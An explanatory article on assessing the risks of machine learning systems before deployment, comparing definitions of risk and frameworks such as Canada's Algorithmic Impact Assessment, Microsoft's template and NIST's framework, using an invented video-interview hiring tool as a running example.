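# Assessing the risks of machine learning systems before deployment, and the problem of abstract definitions of risk

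## What a risk assessment is, and what an abstract definition leaves open

A risk assessment of a machine learning system is a procedure for identifying the harms the planned system could cause and judging how likely and how severe each would be. Companies and public bodies carry one out before they put the system to use, usually with a questionnaire, template, technical standard or legal test. The assessor, the person or team that does the work, often works for the firm that built the system or the one buying it. The outcome can decide whether the project goes ahead and which legal duties apply to it.

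Risk assessment was practised long before it was applied to machine learning. Nuclear engineers were analysing the likelihood of catastrophic accidents in the 1970s, and similar questions about smoking, food safety and global warming led to a separate discipline, risk science, in the 1980s, as Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Civil aviation and the transport of hazardous materials also have long traditions of risk assessment. Machine learning took over a vocabulary that engineers had developed largely for physical accidents such as crashes, leaks and explosions, and that vocabulary is less suited to events such as turning down a job applicant.

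### The system and its model

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The trained program that turns an input into an output is called the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole vehicle. The system includes the model along with user interfaces, content filters and whatever else people need to use it. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, researchers from Salesforce and the National University of Singapore, define a machine learning system slightly more narrowly, as the part or parts of a software system that rely on machine learning. They also treat the model as only the core of the system, and they warn against neglecting the components around it.

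In an invented example, an employer with more applicants than its recruiters can meet buys a tool that interviews them by video. Applicants answer set questions on a webcam, a speech recogniser turns the answers into text, a model scores the text, and a rule determines from the score who goes on to the next round. Even if the scoring model worked exactly as its developers intended, the tool could turn away good people because the recogniser transcribed their answers wrongly or because somebody set the pass mark badly.

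A system's risk depends as much on how it is used as on how it is built. Tan and colleagues give the example of a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program, which does little harm when it gives feedback on ungraded homework but much more when it marks the national exam that decides who gets into university. An assessor who looked only at the model would miss this difference.

Deployment is the point at which a system goes into operational use. The reason to assess the interview tool before then is that nobody has yet lost a job because of it. Checking afterwards can also be difficult. Tan and colleagues point out that a company selling a machine learning platform may have no access to its customers' data, and so cannot tell whether a customer is using the system to cause harm. It is also hard to find out whether a vulnerable group fares worse than others unless someone collects demographic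 data on users. But an early assessor has no record of what this system does to people and must reason about harms that have not happened, so the assessment depends heavily on the definitions.

### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a loss or injury to a person, a group, an organisation or the environment. A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm. If the speech recogniser performs poorly on a regional accent, that weakness is a hazard, and the harm is that a qualified applicant with the accent loses the chance of a job. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and severity is how bad it would be. In safety work, risk most commonly means a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity.

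*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the interview tool, an assessor would have to ask how many applicants speak with the accent, how often the recogniser fails on their speech, and whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision.

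People who write about AI often mix these words up. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. A team that lists inadequate fail-safes under "harms" has identified a hazard but still has to work out who gets hurt. Even careful glossaries differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines it as a condition. Depending on the glossary, the hazard in the interview tool could be the employer's decision to screen people with it or the recogniser's weakness.

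According to Tan and colleagues, an impact assessment covers the good and bad consequences of both existing and planned projects, while a risk assessment covers only the possible bad consequences of planned ones. They add that a risk assessment can also reveal the faults in a system that lie behind its impacts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) instead follows an ISO/IEC standard in treating impact assessment as one method within risk analysis. Both kinds of assessment differ from risk management, which includes risk assessment as well as controlling risks and monitoring them over a system's life.

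### Three definitions of risk

The most general definition of risk comes from *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers guidelines to organisations of every kind. The EU AI Act gives a legal definition in Article 3(2), which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page. Tan and colleagues chose a third definition for their study of machine learning.

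| Source | Risk is | To apply it, the assessor must already know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | whose objectives, and which |
| EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text | the probability that harm occurs, combined with how severe that harm is | what counts as harm |
| Tan and colleagues | "the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood of occurrence" | which events and consequences matter |

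ISO 31000 defines an effect as any deviation from what was expected, including a positive one. An employer unsure whether the interview tool will fill posts faster than planned therefore faces a risk, even though faster hiring would be welcome. The standard covers risks that organisations face, so the objectives are mainly the organisation's own. ISO counts people affected by a decision as stakeholders, but its definition of risk does not mention them. The employer would take a rejected applicant into account if it has made fair treatment one of its objectives, or if the applicant might sue.

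The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, in wording almost identical to that of Guide 51. Guide 51 also defines harm, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Article 3 of the Act originally defined 68 terms, but harm was not among them. An annotated copy of *Article 3* shows that the amendments of July 2026 added two definitions of company size and left the definition of risk unchanged. The closest the article comes to listing harms is its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. That definition classifies events that have already happened, and it uses the word "harm" without explaining it. A recital adds that harm may be material or immaterial, which broadens the term without setting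 its limits.

Tan and colleagues credit their definition of risk, a combination of consequences and likelihood, to Guide 73, ISO's 2009 risk vocabulary. But the entry, as InterPARES Trust quotes it in its terminology database, has the same main definition as ISO 31000, based on objectives, and mentions the combination in a note on how people often express risk. Without the reference to objectives, the consequence can fall on the applicant rather than the organisation. But the definition also no longer indicates what makes a consequence bad, so Tan and colleagues have to supply that through the taxonomy of failures and harms that fills the rest of their paper.

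None of the three definitions lists specific harms, so the assessor has to decide what counts. Suppose an applicant finds it humiliating to plead for a job in front of a machine. Under ISO 31000, this is a risk of the tool if it bears on somebody's objectives; under the AI Act, if humiliation is a harm; and under the 2022 definition, if it belongs among the consequences worth counting.

There are good reasons for such generality. ISO wrote its standard for any activity in any industry, and a definition that fits a bridge, a toy and a bank cannot be very specific. Naming the harms can also exclude some that matter, as Guide 51 shows. An unfair rejection damages nobody's property and, in most cases, nobody's health, so it would hardly count as a harm under the guide. Safety engineers have begun to consider other harms, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazards in their field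 as sources of physical, environmental and "increasingly some psychological" harm. But an assessor who kept to the guide's definition would still leave out the interview tool's main victims.

### From a vague definition to a faulty assessment

Tan and colleagues argue that this openness does damage. Their reasoning, partly spelled out and partly implied, runs as follows:

1. Most frameworks for risk and impact assessment, and the laws proposed when they wrote, leave "risk", "impact" or "harm" ill-defined. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, for instance, treats impact as a component of risk and defines neither.
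2. A finished assessment has to be about particular harms, so the job of defining them falls to the assessor.
3. Assessors do the job differently. Some will read a vague term in whatever way suits their position, on purpose or without noticing, and some will keep to the harms that are easy to measure.
4. Assessments may therefore come out inconsistent and incomplete.

The two faults in the last step, incompleteness and inconsistency, can each occur without the other. An assessment is incomplete if it misses a harm that it should have covered. Assessments are inconsistent if two teams examine the same system and reach different results. If two teams both consider the recogniser's trouble with accents and neither considers what happens to the stored videos, their assessments agree but are both incomplete. If both teams list every harm, but one calls a wrongful rejection grave and the other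 calls it minor, their lists are complete but their results are inconsistent.

Inconsistency and omission also need different evidence. Comparing two assessments can reveal an inconsistency, but finding a harm that both omit requires an outside source, such as a record of harms that similar systems have caused. A remedy for one fault can also worsen the other. For example, a short fixed list of harms would make assessments more consistent, but assessors would all miss any harm left off the list.

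Anyone can check the first step of the argument by reading the frameworks. The second step is sound but incomplete, since drafters sometimes leave the job to the assessor deliberately. Under Guide 51, the drafters of each standard should decide whether their committee will perform the risk assessment itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave it to the manufacturer, for hazards that the manufacturer identifies. Company policy or court decisions may also settle what the definition leaves open before the assessor has to.

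The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is an empirical claim. Assessors with the same training and employer might fill the gap in much the same way. Wilson and colleagues, following risk science, hold that risk exists objectively but that any description or measurement of it is "inter-subjective at best" and depends on the circumstances in which it is made. That makes disagreement likely but doesn't show how large it is. Tan and colleagues don't measure it either. They report no trial in which several assessors judged the same system, and no comparison of finished assessments. They write that abstract talk of risk "may result in" these faults, and they explicitly leave assessing the risks in their taxonomy to future work. Their paper gives a plausible mechanism, but only measurement can show whether assessors disagree in practice, and by how much.

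### Four things a definition can leave open

A definition of risk can be abstract in several ways. It may not specify which harms count, who may suffer them, how the system could cause them, what the points on the rating scale mean, or where the cut-off for acceptable risk lies.

Organisations left to decide whose harms count have tended to count harms to themselves. Tan and colleagues looked at older work on software risk and found that only one of the twelve risks in Susan Sherer's taxonomy concerned effects on users, society or the environment. In a larger taxonomy by Ronald Higuera and Yacov Haimes, only two of sixty-four did. An assessor from that tradition might list lawsuits and cancelled contracts as risks on the form for the interview tool, while an advocate for job seekers might just as correctly list lost wages.

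Even when two assessors name the same harm, they may have different causes in mind. Discrimination, for example, could come from the speech recogniser, the data behind the scoring model, or the pass mark. These causes differ in likelihood and need different fixes, so if an entry names only the harm, the next person has little to check.

Assessors can also interpret the same point on a rating scale differently. A "severe" harm might mean a death to someone who used to assess medical devices and a lost job offer to someone from personnel. An anchor, a concrete description or number that fixes what a point on the scale means, reduces this variation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* contains one for language models, in which "critical" covers, among other things, discriminatory harm that may injure several people physically or mentally. By that anchor,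 one applicant's unfair rejection is not critical, even if the assessor feels that it is.

Of the things an abstract definition of risk leaves open, the cut-off for acceptable risk is the one that official texts most openly leave for others to set. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so someone still has to find out what those values are. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that EU legislators postponed the AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, partly so that companies would first have standards to turn the law into concrete procedures. Yet the draft European standard on risk management, summarised on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify an acceptable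 level.

Hiring is unusual in having a numerical threshold for unfairness. Under a familiar test of disparate impact, an outcome is unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If half of that group is selected, the threshold for every other group is 40%. Two assessors of the interview tool could easily apply this test and get the same result. But the 80% figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and Wilson and colleagues note that there is currently no empirical evidence that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

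## Choosing a framework: how the main kinds are built

Governments, companies and standards bodies publish frameworks for assessing risk, so an assessor rarely has to start from a bare definition. An assessor who picks a framework also accepts the decisions already made about what to examine. There are four main kinds. A scored questionnaire, such as the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, turns answers into points. An open template, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, is a form with headings and blank boxes. A process standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how an organisation should manage risk but leaves the organisation to design its own assessment. A list of regulated uses, such as the one in the EU AI Act, sets legal duties according to what a system is used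 for.

| Kind | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questionnaire | Mostly multiple-choice answers about the project, the system and its data | A formula adds up points | A score and an impact level |
| Open template | Written descriptions of uses, people affected and possible harms | The team matches harms to company requirements, and reviewers check the form | A signed document without a score |
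| Process standard | The organisation's own aims, methods and criteria | The organisation works through recommended activities | Whatever records and decisions the organisation has chosen to produce |
| List of regulated uses | The system's intended purpose | The assessor compares the purpose with the list | A legal class and its duties |

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for projects covered by the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigating it. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the final results.

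The answers determine an impact level in three steps:

1. Each answer to a risk question adds points, weighted by how much risk the secretariat thinks it brings to the project. The sum is the raw impact score, which can reach 169.
2. The mitigation answers add up separately, to at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, 15% comes off its raw score. If it earns less, nothing comes off. The result is the current score.
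3. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, falls into one of four bands: Level I (little to no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

Suppose a government department buys the video interview tool and fills in the questionnaire. The maximum scores below are current, but the department's points are invented.

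| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Interview tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 4 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 17 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 48 |

A raw score of 48 is 28.4% of 169, which would put the tool at Level II. But suppose the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points. That is 80.5%, just over the threshold, so the raw score is reduced by 15%, or 7.2 points. The current score is then 40.8, or 24.1% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level I. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, the score would not be reduced and the tool would stay at Level II. It would then need peer review, which is mandatory for projects at Levels II, III and IV but not at Level I, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision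 Systems*.

The reduction is all or nothing, and it can lower a project by one level at most. It changes the level only if the raw score is near the bottom of a band, at roughly 26–29%, 51–59% or 76–88%. Elsewhere in a band, a department gets the same level whether it has excellent safeguards or none. For example, a system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85% after the reduction, well inside Level IV.

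The formula also departs from the usual idea of risk as likelihood combined with severity. Its questions appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and none of them requires an estimate of how likely a particular harm is. The formula adds up points for many features of a project, so a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. The data questions are worth up to 55 points and the impact questions up to 52, so a system with harmless effects and complicated data could end up at the same level as one with serious effects and simple data.

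Missing knowledge can lower the score too, because a department that does not know an answer has to select the option worth the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A buyer who cannot find out whether the vendor's algorithm takes account of race or sex would answer as though it did not. The 2025 revision added an "unsure" option to a few questions, including one on whether the training data represents the people the system serves, but most questions still lack one.

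The questionnaire specifies that the assessor should consider the people subject to the decision, and it lists broad areas in which they could be harmed: rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests. It also sets the cut-offs between levels, which determine which duties apply, but a department still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

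The ratings are much less definite. For each area of impact, the assessor chooses among "little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high", which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat doesn't define in the question text. The assessor must justify the choice in writing, which helps a reader see why a team chose "moderate" but doesn't ensure that another team would choose the same rating. Equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy share a single rating, so an assessor who expects a large effect on privacy and none on equality has to decide how to combine them. The duration scale is more definite because its options mention months and years.

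Tan and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the questionnaire for lacking a well-defined taxonomy of impacts and for not examining the system in detail. The first criticism still applies, because the areas of impact are still broad headings. The second is weaker now. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, from about 2024, lists one question about the system, worth no points, and two about the algorithm. There are now nine of each. But someone can know that an algorithm is hard to explain, for example, without knowing which harm it could cause or how.

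The officials in charge of the assessment seem aware that answers vary. They call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page mentions a guide meant to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses".

### The questionnaire applied to a real interview tool

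The secretariat has used the questionnaire on a product much like the invented interview tool. Its human resources staff planned a pilot of Knockri, a commercial platform that hosts and scores recorded job interviews. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* describes an audio-based interview for administrative and executive posts. The software transcribes each answer, picks out the work-related behaviours the candidate mentions, and calculates what share of a prepared list they cover.

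The published form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, lists the points for every answer. The raw score was 33, the mitigation score 37 and the current score 28, which put the project at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 16 of the 33 raw points, and 12 of those came from three answers: the software connects to other IT systems, an outside party collected the training data, and an outside party collected the recordings. The likely effects on candidates' rights, dignity, health and economic interests each received one point, the lowest rating.

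The team expected little or no effect on economic interests because the number of vacancies stays the same however the government selects people, and because many candidates presumably have jobs already. This is a fair point about candidates as a group, but a qualified candidate whom the software wrongly marks down loses a salary. The questionnaire refers to the economic interests "of individuals", which seems to favour considering each candidate's losses, but the team considered candidates as a group and explained its reasoning openly.

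Low ratings were defensible for this pilot. A human resources adviser was to review every candidate regardless of the software's score, and candidates could ask for an in-person interview instead or challenge their results. A private employer that let the same software reject people automatically would have much less reason to choose the lowest ratings.

Other answers are harder to defend. The team said the system would not use personal information as input, but its input is recordings of candidates speaking, and later in the same form the team describes those recordings, along with email addresses, as personal information. The team also said the system would make no assessments requiring judgement or discretion, although the software would do part of an interviewer's work.

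The project's impact level may depend on whether "undertaking" a privacy impact assessment means starting it or finishing it. If the maximum scores on the older Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, applied to this assessment, the team needed 36.8 mitigation points to qualify for the reduction, and it had 37. One of those points was for having "undertaken" a privacy impact assessment. The form gives April 2024 as the estimated completion date for that work, but the Open Government Portal lists the results as released on 28 February. If "undertaken" means finished, the mitigation score falls to 36 and the team loses the reduction. The raw score of 33 is then 26% of the maximum, which moves the project to Level II.

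At Level I, the team had to publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common results, but did not need peer review or staff training. At Level II, an outside expert might have caught the problem with the answer about personal information.

### Microsoft's open template

Microsoft's template involves no arithmetic. Microsoft (2022) published it in June 2022 after several years of internal development, and still offers it among its *Tools and practices*. Microsoft says that under its Responsible AI Standard, teams complete the template early in a system's development, typically when defining the product, and named reviewers then examine it.

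The team first describes the system, where it will operate and its intended uses. For each use, it lists the stakeholders, the people and organisations that have an interest in the system or are affected by it. The table has two blank boxes for each stakeholder, one for potential benefits and one for potential harms. A team assessing the interview tool might write that recruiters save time and that applicants may be rejected unfairly. A more imaginative team might add humiliation. Either team could complete the table without considering people with regional accents.

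Later parts of the form are more directive. One of Microsoft's three fairness goals applies to any system that directly affects access to employment, housing, education and similar opportunities. The interview tool's assessor must therefore name the demographic groups that deserve priority and explain how the tool might affect each, though the team still chooses the groups. The team must also consider foreseeable failures, including false positives and false negatives. For the interview tool, these would be unsuitable applicants who go through to the next round and suitable ones who don't. Finally, the team has to consider misuse, and whether it would affect marginalised groups differently.

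Microsoft also uses three yes-or-no triggers to identify what it calls Sensitive Uses. One covers systems that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, including employment, so two assessors of the interview tool should both answer yes. Another covers "significant physical or psychological injury", which is less clear-cut because assessors may disagree about whether an applicant's humiliation is significant.

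Finally, the team lists all the harms in one table, with columns for the corresponding company goal and initial ideas for mitigation. The table has no column for likelihood or severity, so a wrongful rejection and a webcam that freezes halfway through an answer could appear in neighbouring rows with nothing to show that one is worse. The team discusses the unmitigated harms with potential reviewers, but the form has no rule for deciding which of them should stop a release. At minimum, a manager checks that the assessment is complete, which is easier than checking that it is correct.

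The template's best-defined scales are about technology. To rate the complexity of the system's task, for example, the assessor chooses among three descriptions with examples. Spell-checking is simple because people easily agree on the correct answer, and writing prose on request is complex because they don't. These descriptions anchor the rating, but the template has nothing comparable for harms.

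The template does more than the Canadian questionnaire to identify particular harms and the people harmed, but less to compare them. The humiliated applicant has an obvious place in the stakeholder table, whereas the questionnaire would cover that applicant only through a joint rating for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The template connects harms to failures of the system, but a team can describe a failure without identifying the component responsible. How many harms a team finds with the template depends largely on the team itself. Microsoft's separate Harms Modeling framework gives more help. Tan and colleagues note that it contains thirty-eight kinds of impact, with example questions for each.

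### What sixteen frameworks had in common in 2022

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares sixteen frameworks selected from a search in November 2022, nine of them from government agencies. It leaves out academic proposals to focus on frameworks that people were using. The sample includes the Canadian questionnaire, Microsoft's template and a draft of NIST's framework.

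Xia and colleagues classed thirteen of the sixteen frameworks as procedural, meaning they have definite inputs, steps and outputs. All thirteen used a questionnaire or checklist. They concluded that the results rely mainly on the assessor's subjective judgement and could reflect personal beliefs and experience. They based this on the design of the frameworks and did not compare completed assessments.

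They also looked for four risk factors. They use "hazard" to mean a source of harm outside the system, such as an attacker who wants the interview tool's stored videos. A vulnerability is a weakness inside the system, such as the speech recogniser's trouble with accents, which many other writers would also call a hazard. Exposure means the people or things that could be harmed, here the applicants. A mitigation risk is the risk that remains after a safeguard is in place, or a new risk that the safeguard creates. For instance, if the employer keeps recordings for longer so that applicants can appeal, the attacker can steal more of them.

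None of the sixteen frameworks specified which of these factors it covered, so Xia and colleagues had to infer this from the questions. All sixteen covered vulnerabilities in some way, and fifteen covered hazards and exposure. Only two, from the New South Wales government and the Dutch organisation ECP, covered mitigation risks, and both did so briefly. The New South Wales framework covered them only with the question "Are there any residual risks?", which an assessor can answer with a single word.

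The frameworks also left out practical details. Only a Dutch government framework specified who should answer the questions at each stage, and none listed the money, data or tools that each step needs. Two teams could therefore comply with the same framework while using very different people and budgets.

Xia and colleagues call the missing qualities "concreteness" and "connectedness". How concrete a question is depends on the reader. "Have you tested the system for bias?" may seem concrete to a manager, but the engineer who has to answer it still needs to know which groups to test, on what data, and how large a difference matters. Xia and colleagues criticize frameworks that only look concrete, for example by listing the sources of bias without any method for dealing with them.

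A framework is connected when concrete techniques at its lower levels support the general questions at the top. For example, the manager's question about bias in the interview tool would lead to a specified test of the speech recogniser's error rate for each accent, and the result would lead to a specified remedy. The manager would need grounds for trusting the test but would not have to understand it. Xia and colleagues also wanted questions to follow from one another. They found some of this in one framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, an online tool in which earlier answers can change later questions.

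Neither term has a precise measure. Xia and colleagues selected their sample by having one author score each candidate framework 1, 0.5 or 0 for concreteness and two others review the scores. They acknowledge that the concept is subjective and the method is not foolproof.

Some frameworks have since moved in the direction the study recommended. In the 2025 text of the Canadian questionnaire, a department that has tested its system on different groups must state whether it found differences in performance. If it did, it must also state whether the differences are justified and whether it has dealt with their consequences. Another question covers people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, the main worry with the interview tool. However, the questionnaire still does not specify a test or how large a difference must be to count.

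### Process standards, and the case for keeping them general

The three descriptive frameworks in the sample, from NIST, Singapore and the engineering association IEEE, offered general guidance rather than a set procedure. NIST's has four parts. For the interview tool, an employer would assign responsibility for it (govern), work out who will use it and what could go wrong (map), test how often it goes wrong (measure), and decide what to do about the results (manage). Xia and colleagues describe the 2022 draft as non-prescriptive. It presented desirable outcomes that organisations could adapt to their needs, and a companion playbook suggested ways to achieve those outcomes.

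NIST kept the four parts in the first full version, published in January 2023, and explicitly declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An employer could follow the whole framework and still have to invent its own rating scale and cut-off.

International standards followed. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the general process of ISO 31000 to AI, in which an organisation establishes the context, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks. It also adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk, which centres on the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing the effects of AI systems on individuals, groups and society. This does much to settle whose harms count. But because the guidance is written for organisations of every type, it cannot specify how bad a lost job offer is or how many wrongful rejections are too many.

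Definitions of risk are kept general because one text must serve many industries, and the same reason applies to rating scales. A scale that defined "severe" as a death would suit a hospital but be nearly useless for hiring, where almost nothing would count as severe. A detailed text would also need revision whenever developers found a new use for the technology. Although Xia and colleagues are interested in concreteness, they accept that an abstract framework can help an organisation see where its practices need work.

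The Canadian questionnaire can be more specific because it serves one government. Several of its questions mean little elsewhere, such as those on federal security classifications and on whether a department has presented its project to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. A private employer would have to remove these and reconsider the weights of the rest, because the weights reflect the secretariat's view of how much each question matters in public administration.

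But the argument for general standards depends on somebody supplying the detail, whether a regulator, an industry association or the organisation itself. Xia and colleagues found that the general frameworks in their sample gave little guidance on how to adapt them to a particular setting. An employer that adopts NIST's framework for the interview tool could write down, before the assessment begins, that a wrongful rejection counts as a high impact whatever the applicant's other prospects. Otherwise each assessor will have to decide that alone, as they would with only the definition in ISO 31000.

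## Deciding which harms count, and for whom

Whichever framework the assessor chooses, they still have to list the harms that the interview tool could cause. Microsoft's template has an empty box for them, and the headings in the Canadian questionnaire are so broad that the assessor must imagine what belongs under each. Watkins, Moss and colleagues argue in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that deciding what counts as an impact is an ethical choice, because it puts one set of concerns or communities ahead of another. The assessor has to decide whether to count losses to the employer or to applicants, whether to look at individuals or groups, whether a harm has to be physical, and how far ahead to look.

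### Whose harm, what kind, and over what period

The same mistake can harm both the employer and the applicant, but one may lose far more than the other. If the tool rejects a good applicant when fifty others are just as good, the employer loses almost nothing, but the applicant still loses a salary. An assessor who counts only the employer's losses would therefore rate wrongful rejections as least serious when jobs are scarce, which is when they hurt applicants most.

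Counting individuals and comparing groups can also give different answers. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply, and 100 of them have a regional accent that the speech recogniser transcribes poorly. The tool wrongly rejects 20 of the people with the accent (20%) and 45 of the other 900 (5%). An assessor who counts individuals would worry mostly about the 45, while one who compares groups would see that the accent quadruples a person's chance of being wrongly rejected.

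Neither count is enough alone. The selection rates here are 80% and 95%, a ratio of 84%, so the tool would pass the 80% test of disparate impact even though one group's error rate is four times the other's. The employer could also close that gap by making the tool wrongly reject 20% of all applicants, which would wrongly reject another 135 people.

An assessor of hiring software who counted only physical harm would find almost nothing to list, and applicants complain mostly about other things. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and found a cluster about hiring software, including "one-way AI interview software". People called such tools dehumanising and objected that they could not find out how the software evaluated them and that it did not properly accommodate disabilities.

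The period an assessment covers matters because some harms take years to appear. An applicant learns of a rejection within days and may feel the loss of income for months. Later, someone may steal the stored videos, or the employer may retrain the scoring model on the people it let through, so that early mistakes shape later decisions. If many employers buy the same tool, an applicant it scores wrongly could be rejected by all of them. Watkins and colleagues note that before deployment, an assessor works from existing information such as earlier uses and test results. A test can quickly reveal transcription errors, but it can't show what happens when many employers use the same tool.

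An employer, an applicant and a regulator would probably make these choices differently. The lists below are invented, but each reflects a reasonable reading of "harm".

| Who draws up the list | Harms near the top | Harms easily left out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Missing good candidates, lawsuits, bad publicity, applicants who cheat | Lost wages, humiliation |
| Applicant | Losing the job, having no person to appeal to, humiliation, losing control of the video | Differences between groups, which no single applicant can see |
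| Regulator | Unequal selection rates, unlawful use of recordings, lack of disability accommodations | Errors that fall equally on every group |

A wrongful rejection could appear on all three lists, as a missed hire for the employer, a lost salary for the applicant and part of a selection rate for the regulator. The regulator's list also depends on its legal powers, since a data protection authority would start with the recordings and an equality body with the selection rates. Applicants also differ in their views. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a study of harms from the use of personal data, found that perceptions of privacy harm vary in complicated ways among demographic groups, possibly because of their different histories and experiences.

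### How forms change the harms people notice

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) studied how filling in a form changes the harms people think of. The participants were 38 students with some knowledge of machine learning who were taking an AI ethics course at a US research university. They worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute class in March 2023. Each team had a machine learning scientist, a product manager, and someone to speak for users or job applicants.

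Every team completed one of three forms for an imaginary company. Twelve students used the Canadian questionnaire, fourteen used Microsoft's template, and twelve used a questionnaire from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The product was a highly realistic video chatbot. Half the students assessed a version that let users choose any kind of conversation partner, and the other half assessed one that held first interviews with job candidates, much like the invented interview tool.

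Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety and privacy, and named the three issues that most needed attention. Half of them chose a different value the second time. Students with the hiring chatbot were more likely to choose fairness, while many with the general chatbot chose safety or human autonomy. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

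The forms also seem to have led students to think of particular harms. Microsoft's template explicitly mentioned stereotyping, and five of the fourteen students who used it newly listed stereotyping among their top issues after the exercise. Nobody with another form did. The US government questionnaire was the only form with a question about people under 18, and several students who used it began to worry about children. Some students also raised issues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses and the need for records that an auditor could check.

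Many students found the forms vague. One wrote that the judgements on safety, reliability and intelligibility required by Microsoft's template were "not well-defined", and that answers could vary greatly from person to person. Another thought the quality of the answers would depend on the team's reliability and creativity. A student who used the Canadian questionnaire complained that its questions did not cover the possible harms, and another complained that none of them made the team consider which groups might suffer most. The Canadian government has since added questions on accessibility.

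These results are suggestive at best. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests because their sample was small, and they point out that students lack the experience of people who work in hiring. The study also had no group that discussed the product without a form, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they had talked about it for an hour. This objection is weaker for the finding on stereotyping, since the teams with other forms had talked just as long. But the study compares individual students' worries before and after, not the teams' finished forms. One student thought that answers would vary with the person filling in the form, but the study did not test this.

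An experiment on healthcare AI also found that preparation affects which harms people list. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with a group that worked with stories and another that also had an interactive discussion. Participants' answers were sorted into 17 types of harm. In the control group, 79% of answers concerned just three: worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy.

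The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i. H is zero if everyone names the same type and about 4.09 if the answers divide equally among all 17 types. H was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for the group with stories alone and 3.70 for the group that also had a discussion. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread, which is about 5, 8 and 13 for the three groups.

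An assessor who fills in a blank box without preparation may therefore list only the obvious harms. But far-fetched harms raise entropy as much as realistic ones do, so a wider spread of harms is not necessarily better. Someone still has to decide which of the extra harms belong in the assessment.

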